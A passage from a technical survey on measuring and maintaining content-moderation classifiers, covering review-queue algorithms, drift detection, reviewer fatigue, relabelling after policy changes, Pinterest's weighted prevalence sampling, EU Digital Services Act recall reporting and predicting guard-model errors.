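where ℓ is how long people will view the post and r is the expected loss per period from the better of the two automatic decisions, keeping or removing it. For a type that is harmful half the time, with all errors equally costly, r is 0.5. For a type that is harmful 95% of the time, r is only 0.05, because removing every post is nearly always right. The algorithm sends a post to review if r × ℓ, multiplied by a constant, is at least the number of posts of that type already waiting. The rule therefore becomes stricter as the queue grows, unlike a fixed threshold.

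In practice, the algorithm has to learn r from reviews. A standard approach is to use the highest value consistent with the data, which favors unfamiliar types. Lykouris and Weng give an example where this fails. Half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but people view text posts for 96 times as long. Even with the highest possible estimate for videos, reviewing a text post prevents more harm, so text posts fill the queue and, with high probability, no video is ever reviewed. With no data on videos, the algorithm estimates their average harm as zero and keeps them all. The expected loss from each video is then 0.95 per period, compared with 0.05 if the algorithm removed them all.

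A few reviews would have fixed this, though each would have made little difference to the video being reviewed. The improved algorithm therefore has a second queue for posts whose labels would be useful later. A post is eligible if the algorithm can't yet tell whether posts of its type are harmful on average. This queue holds only one post at a time, and reviewers always take that post first. For fixed settings, the number of these reviews grows only with the logarithm of time, so they take up a shrinking share of reviewers' work. Lykouris and Weng argue that reserving a fixed part of the workforce for labelling is less efficient, because it can't adjust when the number of posts changes.

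Their guarantee concerns regret, the average loss per period beyond that of an idealised system that has the same number of reviewers and already knows how harmful each type is. With steady arrivals and staffing, K types of post and a longest lifetime of ℓ, the regret is at most on the order of

√(Kℓ) + terms that shrink over time

If posts stay in circulation four times as long, the main term doubles, while the worst-case regret of a fixed-threshold rule can quadruple.

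The guarantee allows the mix of posts and the number of reviewers to change. But it assumes that reviewers always see a post's exact harm, that the distribution of harm within each type never changes, and that the algorithm is given how long each type circulates and how quickly people can review it. These assumptions exclude reviewer error and concept shift. If a policy changed, the algorithm would still treat its old estimates as reliable, so the change would not lead it to put the affected types in the second queue. A new spelling could also go unnoticed if the algorithm grouped it with ordinary posts, which it already reliably estimates to be harmless on average. Because the second queue can miss such changes, it can't replace a random sample.

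### Can monitoring show when to retrain?

Labels from random samples accumulate slowly, so a company would like to detect a shift from unlabelled data. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a system that compares new comments with a reference set and updates the classifier if any of several measures exceeds its threshold. In one test, they trained a classifier on older news comments from Civil Comments and applied it to comments from 2017. In another, they trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments and applied it to DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers.

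| Measure | Needs fresh labels? | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in the character sequences used | No | 0.078, no alarm | 0.280, no alarm |
| Rise in the classifier's average uncertainty | No | 0.007, no alarm | 0.219, alarm |
| Rise in the average toxicity score | No | −0.001, no alarm | 0.141, alarm |
| Rise in the share of comments predicted toxic | No | −0.001, no alarm | 0.165, alarm |
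| Rise in the share of identity attacks | Yes | 0.033, alarm | not available |
| Rise in the share of comments that are toxic and missed | Yes | 0.012, alarm | 0.131, alarm |

The measures that need no labels detected the large shift to DynaHate but missed the smaller one over time. On Civil Comments, every alarm came from a measure that relies on labels. Xin and colleagues suggest that live systems could replace these labels with delayed reviews, disagreement between models or lists of risky words, but did not test the replacements.

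The thresholds would also need to change on a real platform. The last measure triggers an alarm when missed toxic comments rise by 0.5% of all comments. About half of the comments in these tests were toxic, but if only 0.1% of a platform's content were harmful, a classifier could miss all of it without triggering the alarm.

After an alarm, the system retrains a small part of the model on 800 examples. Of these, 280 are toxic comments with low scores, 200 are identity attacks that the classifier probably missed, 200 are harmless comments with high scores, and 120 are comments the classifier is uncertain about. When a dataset lacks identity labels, as DynaHate does, other high-ranking examples replace the identity attacks. The baselines are no update and an update on 800 random examples, balanced between toxic and harmless comments. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from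 published accuracy and recall and the share of toxic comments.

| Update | Civil Comments: recall | Civil Comments: false positive rate | DynaHate: recall | DynaHate: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 22% | 71.1% | 63% |
| Random, balanced | 85.0% | 20% | 81.7% | 70% |
| Selected examples | 87.8% | 21% | 85.2% | 71% |

On Civil Comments, the selected examples raised recall by about three points without adding false positives. On DynaHate, recall rose by 14 points, but the classifier also flagged more harmless comments, and macro F1 barely changed (from 0.533 to 0.534).

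Some of the gain on DynaHate probably comes from a different threshold. Xin and colleagues chose thresholds to reach 85% recall where possible, but they set the original classifier's threshold on old data and the updated classifiers' thresholds on new data. Choosing a new threshold for the original classifier could also have brought its recall on DynaHate close to 85%. A fair test would do this and then compare false positives.

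The method also needs more than 800 labels, because it can only find toxic comments with low scores among comments that are already labelled. In the DynaHate test, it chose the 800 examples from about 1,500 labelled comments and used another 1,500 to set the threshold. The method makes good use of labels a company already has, but it doesn't identify which unlabelled comments to review.

### When reviewers' accuracy changes

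New labels are useful only if they are correct, and an annotator may be less accurate late in a work session. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. In an existing set of image labels, they also found nine annotators who had passed the dataset's attention checks but whose accuracy dropped by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session.

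Mou and colleagues built a system that accounts for such changes when deciding whether to pass a case to a person. It learns how accuracy typically varies over a session and uses feedback on the person's recent answers. On hate speech, it was right 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points more often than a system that assumed the person's accuracy was constant.

None of the three tests involved working moderators. In the hate speech test, the drift was entirely simulated. The researchers invented three patterns (a steady decline, a warm-up followed by fatigue, and an improvement with practice) and applied them to sequences of ten tweets. The simulated reviewers were equally likely to be right on easy and hard tweets. The image test was more realistic because it used the accuracy patterns of three real annotators. When the researchers replayed those annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8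 and 0.8 points, though the last could be due to chance. The third test, on chest X-rays, used a pattern from a published study of fatigue, but the researchers exaggerated the pattern to make the methods easier to compare.

The system can measure a reviewer's accuracy only on cases it sends them, and only if someone later checks the answers. If it stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it won't detect when that person recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest sending the reviewer an occasional case to test for recovery, which is the same remedy as exploring low-scoring posts.

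Audits can provide the checks, but small ones miss moderate changes. For each type of harm, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI audited ten examples labelled undesired and ten with model scores above 50%. They didn't choose examples at random because nearly all would have been safe and easy to agree on. If a reviewer is right 85% of the time, accuracy measured on 20 examples has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so a ten-point drop could easily go unnoticed.

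The method also assumes that the correct labels stay the same. A reviewer who starts to disagree with older labels may be tired or may be correctly applying a new policy. Cases experts have recently relabelled under the current policy can help distinguish the two.

### Dropping or correcting old labels

If only the mix of content or the prevalence of harm has changed, the old labels are still correct and worth keeping. After a policy change, some are wrong, and adding new labels may not be enough. Suppose a log contains 1,000 posts about bogus treatments, of which reviewers marked 30% as harmful under the old policy, but 80% are harmful under the new one. Adding 200 new labels to the old ones gives a harm rate of only 38%. Using the new labels alone gives an estimate of 80%, with a standard error of about three points. Dropping the old labels is therefore reasonable when the company can identify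 the affected kind of post and quickly get new labels for it. Dropping the whole log would also discard correct labels for other posts.

Relabelling keeps more data, but it is often impractical, according to *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify. It also requires the original content, which a company may have deleted.

If a policy change only bans more content, posts already marked as harmful are still harmful, so reviewers need to check only the others. If it only adds exemptions, they need to check only the posts marked as harmful.

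A language model can narrow the search further by labelling the log under both the old policy and the new one, so that people review only the posts on which the two labels differ. *CoPE* (2025), which trains a small model to apply whatever policy it is given, used this kind of comparison to clarify its policies and correct its training labels. The comparison saves the most reviewing time when a revision affects few posts, but it misses any affected post that the language model labels the same way under both policies. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the posts on which the labels agree.

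*Case as Judge* reports that when the social network Xiaohongshu revised its policy on hostility between men and women, the labels of 10,000 posts in a set of 50,000 changed. A fine-tuned model's average recall across four risk levels fell from 76.6% to 65.6%, and its precision fell by a similar amount.

The paper's own system fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%. It finds the 16 cases most similar to each new post in a library of labelled cases. It then takes a vote among the current labels of those that are similar enough, or sends the post to a person if none are. When the policy changes, the company updates the labels in the library without retraining the models. The corrected labels may account for much of the advantage, so the most useful comparison would be with a fine-tuned model retrained on the same corrections.

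A company can also put its policy in a language model's prompt and edit the text when the policy changes. Palla and colleagues point out that this avoids retraining, but that small changes in wording or format, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, can alter the model's decisions. The company then needs fewer labels for training but still needs new ones to check that the model applies the revised policy as intended.

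## How can errors be measured when most content is never reviewed?

A company can measure its classifier's precision by reviewing a random sample of the posts it flagged. Recall also depends on the harmful posts the classifier missed, so the company must also review some unflagged posts. This takes many labels when harm is rare, but sampling by risk score can reduce the number without biasing the estimate. Methods that need no new human labels can help find doubtful decisions, but they don't give reliable error rates.

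On the invented platform of 100,000 posts, the classifier that flags only listed insults flags 2,000 posts, half of them harmful. A random sample of 400 flagged posts would estimate its precision to within about five percentage points. The other 98,000 posts contain 890 harmful ones, or 0.9%, so a random sample of 400 would include about four. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculate how many labels it takes to estimate a share p to within 20% of its true value, 95% of the time:

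n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p) / p

This gives about 10,500 labels here and 96,000 if p is 0.1%. Even with 10,500 labels, the estimated recall could range from about 48% to 58%.

Appeals are easier to collect, but they can't replace either sample. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy looks at a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Meta had probably removed more innocent posts, but the figures don't show how many, because some people are much more likely to appeal than others. Appeals against removals also provide no information about harmful posts that stayed up.

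### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates every day what share of views went to content that broke a given policy. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. If post j has Cⱼ views that day, and Yⱼ is 1 if it breaks the policy and 0 otherwise, the prevalence is

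θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

A language model labels a sample of posts, and people check some of its labels. To choose the sample, the system gives each post a weight based on its views and on a risk score sⱼ from Pinterest's existing safety models:

wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε)

Pinterest sets ν and γ to 1, so the weight is the number of views times the score plus a small constant, ε. The constant gives every viewed post some chance of selection. If a post has no score yet, the system fills one in, such as the day's median. The chance of picking post j on each draw is pⱼ = wⱼ / Σ wₖ.

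The system then undoes the uneven selection by dividing each sampled post by its chance of being picked. For m draws, the Hansen-Hurwitz ratio estimator is

θ̂ = Σ (CᵢYᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (Cᵢ / pᵢ)

This is the weighting identity used earlier for review logs, except that Pinterest knows the probabilities because it set them. The formula assumes that the same post can be sampled more than once. Pinterest can also sample without repeats, and Dobi and colleagues find that the two methods give similar estimates.

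Suppose all posts on the invented platform get the same number of views, the floor is 0.01, and the company makes 2,800 draws. The table shows the average result.

| Kind of post | Posts | Risk score | Draws | Harmful draws | Posts each draw represents | Estimated harmful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed insult | 2,000 | 0.5 | 1,020 | 510 | 1.96 | 1,000 |
| Coded phrase | 8,000 | 0.1 | 880 | 88 | 9.09 | 800 |
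| Neither | 90,000 | 0 | 900 | 0.9 | 100 | 90 |

The estimated prevalence is 1,890 / 100,000, or 1.89%, which is correct. Without the floor, the sample could never include the 90,000 ordinary posts. Both sums in the formula would leave them out, and the estimate would be 1,800 / 10,000, or 18%.

The floor also has to be large enough. Dobi and colleagues use a floor of one millionth in a simulation, which works because their simulated scores are mostly well above zero. With the same floor but the scores in the table, a sample of 2,800 would contain no ordinary posts on about seven days out of eight, and the estimate on those days would still be 18%.

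For the confidence interval, the system calculates a residual for each draw:

eᵢ = (CᵢYᵢ − θ̂Cᵢ) / pᵢ

If X̂ is the average of Cᵢ / pᵢ and ē is the average residual, the estimated variance is

Var(θ̂) ≈ Σ (eᵢ − ē)² / [m(m − 1)X̂²]

and the 95% interval is θ̂ ± 1.96 √Var(θ̂). In the example, this is 1.89% ± 0.28 percentage points. A simple random sample of 2,800 posts would give ± 0.50 points, and it would take about 8,900 random labels to match the weighted sample.

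A bad risk score makes the interval wider but doesn't bias the estimate. If the safety model failed to recognise the coded phrase and scored those posts 0, the sample would include far fewer of them, but each would represent more posts. The estimate would still average about 1.89%, with a margin of ± 0.50 points, no better than random sampling. Dobi and colleagues found the same pattern when they degraded the scores in their simulation. The average error stayed within 0.3% of the true prevalence, while the interval became 27% wider with moderately degraded scores and 63% wider with severely degraded ones. Effective sample size hardly changed, so Pinterest also tracks how many violations each sample contains.

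Relying too heavily on the score can make the estimate less precise. In the simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. With γ at 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1, because a few low-scoring posts had very large weights. On Pinterest, violations were 6 to 11 times as common in samples drawn using the score as in samples drawn by views alone. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so the evidence that the estimates are unbiased comes from theory and simulation.

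Pinterest stores each sampled post's views by country, part of the app and other categories, so one sample can provide estimates for many segments. For one policy, 50,000 labels a day are enough to detect a 6% relative change from one week to another. But more labels won't fix a labeller's mistakes, and Dobi and colleagues say that for many policies, daily changes come less from sampling error than from changes in topics and in how the labeller applies the policy.

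Prevalence based on views also differs from recall. A post that the platform blocks at upload gets no views, so it never enters the calculation. Prevalence can fall because the classifier has improved or because people are posting less harmful content. To calculate recall, the company also needs to know how many harmful posts the classifier caught.

### When the labeller makes mistakes

Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating content. The labeller recognises 90% of violations (its recall, r) and wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless content as violating (its false positive rate, f). The measured prevalence is

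rθ + f(1 − θ) = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.0019

or 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. More than half of the apparent violations are false positives. Lower recall matters much less here, because even a labeller that missed every violation could lower the estimate by at most 0.1 points.

The Rogan-Gladen correction, first developed for medical screening, reverses the calculation with the same formula as Black Box Shift Estimation:

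θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f) = (0.001899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.001

This recovers the true 0.1%, but only if the company knows f very precisely. If experts check 10,000 harmless items and find that the labeller wrongly marked ten as harmful, the estimate of f is 0.1%, give or take about 0.06 percentage points. The corrected prevalence could be from about 0.03% to 0.17%, even before sampling error. Pinterest therefore publishes the uncorrected figure when false positives are few. It applies the correction when f exceeds roughly a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect.

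Error rates can also differ between kinds of content. Suppose news videos get 10% of views, and the labeller wrongly marks 0.55% of harmless news videos but only 0.05% of other harmless content. Weighted by views, f is still 0.1%. But if news videos make up half of the set used to check the labeller, the company will estimate f at 0.3%, and the corrected prevalence will be about −0.12%, which is impossible.

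A shift in content can then look like a change in harm. If news videos grow to 20% of views, the overall f rises to 0.15%, and measured prevalence rises from 0.19% to 0.24% even though true prevalence is still 0.1%. Correcting with the old f would leave part of this false increase. Pinterest avoids both problems by having people check a random part of each day's sample and weighting the results the same way as the main estimate. Estimates for a single segment need that segment's error rates. If news videos also had a true prevalence of 0.1%, correcting their measured prevalence with the overall f would give 0.6%.

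The people who check the labels make mistakes too. Dobi and colleagues compared reviewers with policy experts on two policies. A majority vote of three reviewers had an F1 about three points higher than that of a single reviewer. A majority vote of three language models had an F1 1.8 points lower than the single reviewer's on one policy and 0.6 points lower on the other.

### Recall under the Digital Services Act

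The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argue that these indicators should be precision and recall, because accuracy alone is not very informative when harm is rare. They built a simple keyword filter for Civil Comments that classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

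To make recall affordable to measure, they propose stratified sampling. A classifier scores the content that the moderation system left up, and the company divides it into groups, or strata, by score. People label a random sample from each stratum, and the estimated share of missed violations is

p̂ = Σ (N_h / N) × p̂_h

where N_h is the number of items in stratum h, N is the total and p̂_h is the violating share of that stratum's sample. For a fixed number of labels, the estimate is most precise when each stratum's share of them is proportional to N_h √(p_h(1 − p_h)). Since nobody knows p_h in advance, reviewers first label a small pilot sample from every stratum.

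In the invented example, the 98,000 unflagged posts could form two strata, one with the coded phrase and one with everything else. Dividing the labels between them as efficiently as possible would require about 3,300 labels, compared with 10,500 for simple random sampling. Real classifier scores rarely separate posts this well. When Wei and colleagues applied the method to personal attacks in six Reddit communities, it needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than simple random sampling. They had trained the scoring classifier on a different community, but that mismatch could only make the method less efficient, because people supplied the labels and every stratum was sampled.

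The Reddit study also shows how much recall estimates depend on which removals are counted as catching a personal attack. Wei and colleagues couldn't see why moderators had removed a comment, so they assumed that every removed comment was a personal attack. Their recall estimates, from 10% in r/politics to 84% in r/legaladvice, are therefore upper limits. The r/legaladvice estimate is probably far too high, because moderators there also remove many comments for being off topic.

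The legal requirements have become more specific since that study. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall for each automated system and to describe how they calculated them. Platforms must also give a measure of exposure, such as the percentage of views that went to violating content. The largest platforms report every six months and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. The regulation explicitly names precision and recall, although Davy writes that it "did not touch on metric definitions".

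However, the regulation doesn't specify which items a platform should sample or who decides the correct label. It also asks for recall "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, this would always be 100%, since the system caught every item it removed.

The first reports from the largest platforms in the new format cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures for eight platforms. If a platform's three figures come from the same test items, they also reveal what share of those items were violations. Misses make up π × (1 − recall) of all items, where π is that share, and false positives make up π × recall × (1 − precision) / precision. Together these equal 1 − accuracy, so

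π = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The last column of the table applies this formula.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% at most |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
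| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |

The platforms in the table that report recall above 90% all seem to have used test data made up mostly of violations, which is very unlike ordinary traffic. The others report lower recall on what looks like a more realistic mix. TikTok and Facebook probably measured different things, so the table doesn't show that TikTok's system catches more harm than Facebook's.

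Snapchat is missing from the table because its figures can't all describe the same items. It reported 94% precision and 95% recall, which would put accuracy at 90% or more, but it reported an accuracy of 84%. Snapchat may have combined results from several systems. If other platforms did the same, the implied shares are only rough.

### Estimating errors without new human labels

Some companies promise customers that nobody will read their prompts, which rules out human labels for that traffic. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested whether a second model could predict when a guard model was wrong. The second model takes a text and the guard model's decision as input, and it is trained on labelled public data. The study used 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless prompts, holding out each in turn and training on the other 12.

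The table gives averages over the held-out datasets. The second column is the guard model's accuracy, which is also the score a predictor would get by assuming that the guard model is always right. The other columns show how often different models correctly predicted whether the guard model was right.

| Guard model | Guard model's accuracy | GPT-5.4 with ten examples | Datasets where GPT-5.4 helped | Fine-tuned Phi-4 | Small network using private fingerprints |
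|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 58% | 84% | 11 of 13 | 73% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 68% | 79% | 6 of 13 | 76% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 69% | 83% | 9 of 13 | 76% | 72% |

The GPT-5.4 column uses the best of three ways to choose instructions and examples for each guard model. The gain was largest for the weakest guard model. For Qwen3Guard, GPT-5.4 gave no improvement on more than half of the datasets. For Granite Guardian, the two exceptions were a set of attacks from a prompt-injection contest and a set of harmless prompts. A fine-tuned Llama model did worse than assuming that Qwen3Guard or GPT-OSS-Safeguard was always right. Disguising the text as fingerprints, which even the second model can't read, removed most of the benefit.

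Judging whether a yes-or-no classification is correct means classifying the text again. Much of the gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger classifier than the guard models. That is useful, but the method will miss errors that GPT-5.4 and the guard model both make.

Faulkner and colleagues advise against using the predictions to estimate a guard model's overall accuracy. Among the models that gave probabilities, even the best had an average gap of about 21 points between those probabilities and how often the guard model was right. The probabilities were better for ranking decisions. By keeping only the decisions rated most likely to be correct, the researchers could retain 38% to 52% of all decisions with an error rate of 15%. But they chose the cut-offs using the correct labels for the held-out data, so a company without labels wouldn't know where to set its own.

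A simpler method is to use the classifier's confidence scores. If the scores match real frequencies, adding them up over all unflagged posts gives the expected number of missed violations. This estimate can fail under a distribution shift, when the company most needs a warning. After two rounds of retraining on the invented platform, the classifier gives posts with the new spelling scores near zero, so its scores imply a recall of 100% when the true recall is 69%. The scores are low because these posts resemble the harmless posts the classifier was trained on.

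Classifier scores are more useful when they are corrected with recent human labels. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes a system developed at Facebook that does this. It groups posts by score, estimates the harmful share of each group from recent labels and weights these estimates by the number of posts in each group. The system had about 1,000 new labels a day for each policy and could combine up to 30 days of them. A longer window gives a steadier estimate but can hide a sudden rise in harm.

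### What a sound evaluation reports

The test data should be newer than the training data. For example, a company could train on posts through June, choose its threshold on posts from July and test on each later month separately. A random split would put copies of the same viral post in both the training and test data, and the test data would contain few new words or topics. Reviewers should label every month of test data under the current policy. Otherwise, a policy change could look like a loss of accuracy.

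A classifier meant for new platforms also needs the test described earlier, in which the developer leaves out one site at a time. The developer should report each site's result separately, because an average can hide failures. For example, GPT-5.4 improved predictions about Qwen3Guard by 11 points on average but helped on fewer than half of the datasets.

Estimating recall to within ten percentage points for a subgroup, such as posts in one language, can take about 100 harmful examples. At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding that many through random sampling would take about 100,000 posts per language, or 2.4 million for the EU's 24 official languages. Sampling by risk score reduces this number, but it helps least in languages where the classifier's scores are poor, which are also the ones where recall is most in doubt. Reports should therefore state how many harmful examples each subgroup's result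 is based on.

Reports should give the prevalence of harm in actual use alongside recall and the false positive rate, so that readers can calculate the expected precision. Every estimate also needs an interval that covers both sampling and labelling error. If a random sample of 1,000 posts contains no violations, the true prevalence could still be as high as about 0.37%. Torabi and colleagues report an upper limit in such cases because the common bootstrap method would put that limit at zero. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the labelled posts, so if none of them is a violation, no resample can contain one.
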